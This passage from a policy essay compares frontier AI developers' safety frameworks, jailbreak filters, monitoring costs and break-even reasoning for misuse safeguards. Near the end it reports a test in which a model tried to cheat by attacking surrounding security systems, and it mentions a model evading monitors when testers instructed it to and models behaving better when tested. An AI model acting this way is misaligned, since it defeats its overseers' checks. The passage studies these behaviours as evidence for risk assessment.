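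The city's chemical measure costs $20 million and prevents deaths worth $1.42 million a year. The cost is 14 times the benefit, so the city could refuse the measure. If a release were twice as likely, the cost would be 7 times the benefit and the city might have to pay. The rule is a cost-benefit test that leans towards safety. If it requires precautions that cost up to 10 times their benefit, a precaution's break-even probability falls to a tenth of its usual value, but an employer with no idea of the probability still cannot apply the rule.

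Nuclear engineers design a plant to withstand a defined set of "design-basis" accidents. For many reactors, one of these is the sudden, complete break of the largest cooling pipe. Engineers can then test a design without a probability, as cryptographers do when they assume a constant eavesdropper, but regulators need likelihoods to decide which accidents to include. British nuclear inspectors generally leave out internal faults that should occur less than once in 100,000 years, and they expect a plant to survive natural hazards as severe as those expected once in 10,000 years. The method fails when those judgements are wrong. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan was protected against a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that hit it in March 2011 was about 14 metres high.

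### Triggers and standards

AI developers have mostly written rules about when to add protection. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed capability thresholds first among their shared elements. A capability threshold works like the triggers proposed for a conditional pause, except that crossing it requires new safeguards instead of a halt. Developers also need a standard for how strong those safeguards must be.

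In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy called for these protections if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below one. For Claude Opus 4, the relevant threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

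Triggering safeguards when a company cannot rule out a danger is close to Manson's catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution. It was still reasonable here because the precaution took few resources and was easy to reverse. Anthropic expected only "moderate" extra computing and said it might remove the protections if the model turned out not to need them.

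Anthropic decided separately what the protections had to withstand. It wanted to prevent people from getting step-by-step help with a weapon through universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's restrictions on a wide range of requests. It did not try to hide single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. More than 100 security controls were meant mainly to keep sophisticated non-state groups from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In the same month, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers this security standard covers, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

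These choices in effect define a design-basis attacker, the attacker the protections are designed to stop. The protections may pass every test and still fail against a foreign intelligence service, and whether that matters depends on how likely such a service is to attack.

Triggers of this kind will probably apply more often as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

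Two months later, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. In June it released a similar model, Claude Fable 5, for general use, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, screen every request to Fable 5. At launch, they sent requests about cybersecurity, requests about most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Trusted users could get Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some of these safeguards lifted.

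Anthropic called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for rewards and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. This is good evidence that the filters are hard to beat. To work out the level of risk, someone would also need to estimate how many capable attackers will try, and how many of those who get through could carry out an attack.

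Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its next model, Astra. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

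In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days later. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent and there were no other safeguards, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. OpenAI also uses other safeguards, including classifiers and monitoring of suspicious accounts, so the real odds should be much lower, but it does not say how low they must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had already objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

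Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closer to including likelihood in its standard. The table shows that standard alongside OpenAI's and the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Developer | Trigger | When the safeguards are strong enough |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For example, a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons | There is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
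| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Its safety advisers are confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | A Critical Capability Level, or a lower "tracked" level | The remaining risk is acceptable, considering how well the safeguards work, what other public models can do, and how often similar events have happened and how bad they were |

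Google DeepMind also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". This is roughly the British approach without the numbers. Past frequency is useful evidence about cyberattacks, but much less so about a kind of biological attack that has never happened.

Anthropic has moved away from a fixed limit. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The 2026 version presents the standard in the table as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it, and promises to report regularly on whether a model's benefits justify its risks. It argues that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace.

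*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's honesty about these constraints but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Weighing risks against benefits is more sensible than applying a limit that nobody has defined. But it also makes it easier for a company to approve its own product, unless outsiders can check the estimates of both risks and benefits.

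### Harm thresholds and risk thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The two thresholds are roughly consistent, since 50 deaths valued at $14.2 million each come to $710 million. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with this law and with European rules, uses a similar definition. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold for "severe harm": thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" only for the worst harms, such as threats to humanity's existence.

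A harm threshold determines which outcomes a company must consider. Britain's limit for industrial accidents happens to start at about the same number of deaths as the threshold in California's AI law, but the British regulator attached a frequency to it. The California law refers to likelihood only in the phrase "foreseeable and material". It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

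In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed filling this gap with risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. For example, a company might promise that its model will not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. They thought risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They therefore advised companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and to base everyday decisions on the capability thresholds. They also thought regulators had more legitimacy than companies to decide what risk the public should bear.

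Suppose, for example, that a regulator allows a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance that a model enables a biological attack, and expects ten groups a year to try. Each group may then have at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. If the company's filter stops nine attempts in ten, the model without the filter may give each group at most a 1-in-1,000 chance. The regulator's risk limit has now given the company both a standard for the filter and a capability limit for the model. If the regulator had expected 100 groups, the same model would need a filter that stops 99 attempts in 100.

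Regulators have adopted only part of this idea. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to define measurable tiers of risk, decide which are acceptable and leave a safety margin. Developers must describe the tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. OpenAI says its hacking tiers incorporate such estimates, but it describes the tiers by what a model can do. None of the frameworks in the table sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

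In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI publicly promised that its models would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. That rate is easy to check, but it measures how often the filter fails rather than how much harm the failures could do. A 1-in-20 failure rate might be harmless for a weak model but intolerable for one that can design a virus.

### What safeguards cost

Companies have measured some of the drawbacks of safeguards. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that a version of their classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A year later, they had reduced the extra computing to about 1% and wrongful refusals to about 0.05%. Because the drawbacks of a given level of protection can shrink quickly, there is good reason to review safeguards often.

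Fable 5's classifiers interrupted far more work. Anthropic reported that they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions, counting both dangerous and harmless requests. It had deliberately set a wide safety margin, which was widest in biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic" and the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. An August update reduced the diversions in biology by about 85%, so people could ask about their lab results, but the model was still not usable for professional biology research.

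Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. The filters also hindered safety testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent evaluators who could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

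One episode shows how a safeguard can do more harm than it prevents. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted foreign access to the model because researchers at Amazon had got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone for almost three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the classifier barely reduced the risk of an attack, and its main benefit may have been to help restore access.

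OpenAI's main burden was monitoring its own systems. It estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers. It also stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. Anthropic later delayed a training run too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitoring Astra's use of tools for customers has a "significant compute cost", and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. The amount of computing used for monitoring is therefore a poor measure of the protection it provides.

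### A break-even calculation for a misuse filter

A company can apply the break-even formula to costs like these. Suppose it is choosing between a broad biology filter and a refined one. Almost all of these numbers are assumed:

- People send the model 10 billion requests a year (assumed).
- The broad filter wrongly diverts 2% of them and the refined filter 0.3% (assumed, though the 85% difference matches Anthropic's improvement).
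- Each wrongly diverted request costs the user 50 cents in time and quality (assumed).
- Either filter needs $100 million of extra computing a year (assumed).
- A biological attack would kill 100,000 people (assumed), a loss of $1.42 trillion at $14.2 million per life.
- The broad filter would prevent 60% of the attacks that the model would otherwise make possible, and the refined filter 50% (assumed).

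| Choice | Yearly cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined filter instead of none | $115 million | 50% | 1 in 6,200 |
| Broad filter instead of none | $200 million | 60% | 1 in 4,300 |
| Broad filter instead of refined | $85 million more | 10 percentage points more | 1 in 1,700 |

Suppose the chance of an attack without any filter is 1 in 3,000 a year. The broad filter then prevents more expected loss than it costs, so a company that compared it only with having no filter would keep it. But compared with the refined filter, it costs an extra $85 million and prevents an extra expected loss of only $47 million, so the refined filter is the better choice. Under the British rule with a factor of 10, the company would have to keep the broad filter, because the extra cost is less than twice the extra benefit. People who agree on all these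 estimates could therefore still choose different filters if they disagree about how far to lean towards safety.

Lost research is the least certain cost. If the broad filter delayed medical work that would have saved ten lives a year, its extra cost would rise by $142 million, and it would be worth that extra cost only if the chance of an attack were above about 1 in 630. A company could avoid much of this loss by giving verified researchers separate access, as Anthropic has begun to do.

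The probability should include only attacks that depend on this model. If an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, the filter prevents little. OpenAI therefore allows itself to relax its safeguards when a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and that OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. The reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one will influence the standard for the others.

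### Choosing among biology, cyberattack and loss of control

Developers also have to divide their engineers and computing among several threats, and they often cite severity to justify how they do it. Google DeepMind (2025) described its framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity". OpenAI prioritizes testing for biological abilities over chemical ones because biological attacks could be worse. Severity alone cannot rank dangers, but the companies also give other reasons.

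OpenAI tracks a danger most closely if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm, tests must be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must be severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself qualify. Nuclear weapons do not, even though they could be at least as destructive as most cyberattacks. OpenAI explains that building a bomb requires classified knowledge and material that is very hard to obtain, and that it cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. The scarcity of material is a good reason to expect fewer attacks, but the difficulty of studying the danger does not make an attack less likely, although it is a reason to spend testing money elsewhere.

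Anthropic also cites evidence about likelihood in its case for its biology filter. Its tests showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to build a weapon, and American intelligence agencies have assessed that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. For cyberattacks, Anthropic argues that many criminals could make money from such a model and would work hard to get around the safeguards. Such attackers are much more common than people who want to start a pandemic, so cybersecurity could deserve as much protection as biology even if each attack did far less damage.

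Anthropic's written policy does not reflect this. Its table of capability thresholds covers biological and chemical weapons, AI systems that might sabotage human plans, and the automation of research, but not cyberattacks. Yet Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it feared cyberattacks, and in the month before Fable 5's release it doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. The company seems to have followed the evidence instead of its table, which was probably wise, but outsiders cannot use the table to predict what the company will protect against next.

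Companies can gather evidence about the likelihood of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, by tempting their models to misbehave. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents faced extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Astra's predecessor tried to do this 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. That is a reason to worry less about Astra than about its predecessor, though a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

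Anthropic has a different reason to watch the automation of AI research closely. Faster research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner, so preparing for automation may reduce several risks at once. This is a good argument for giving it priority, but its strength depends on how much sooner the other dangers would arrive and how likely each one is. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its framework does not include the estimates, so readers cannot check whether they support its priorities.

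The most explicit ranking rule so far is for jailbreaks, and Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The last two scores bear on likelihood, so a devastating jailbreak that hardly anyone could find or use would not necessarily rank first. But if the companies simply add the scores, as the Department of Homeland Security did with its scores for possible targets, a jailbreak that nobody will ever use could still outrank one that criminals are already sharing.
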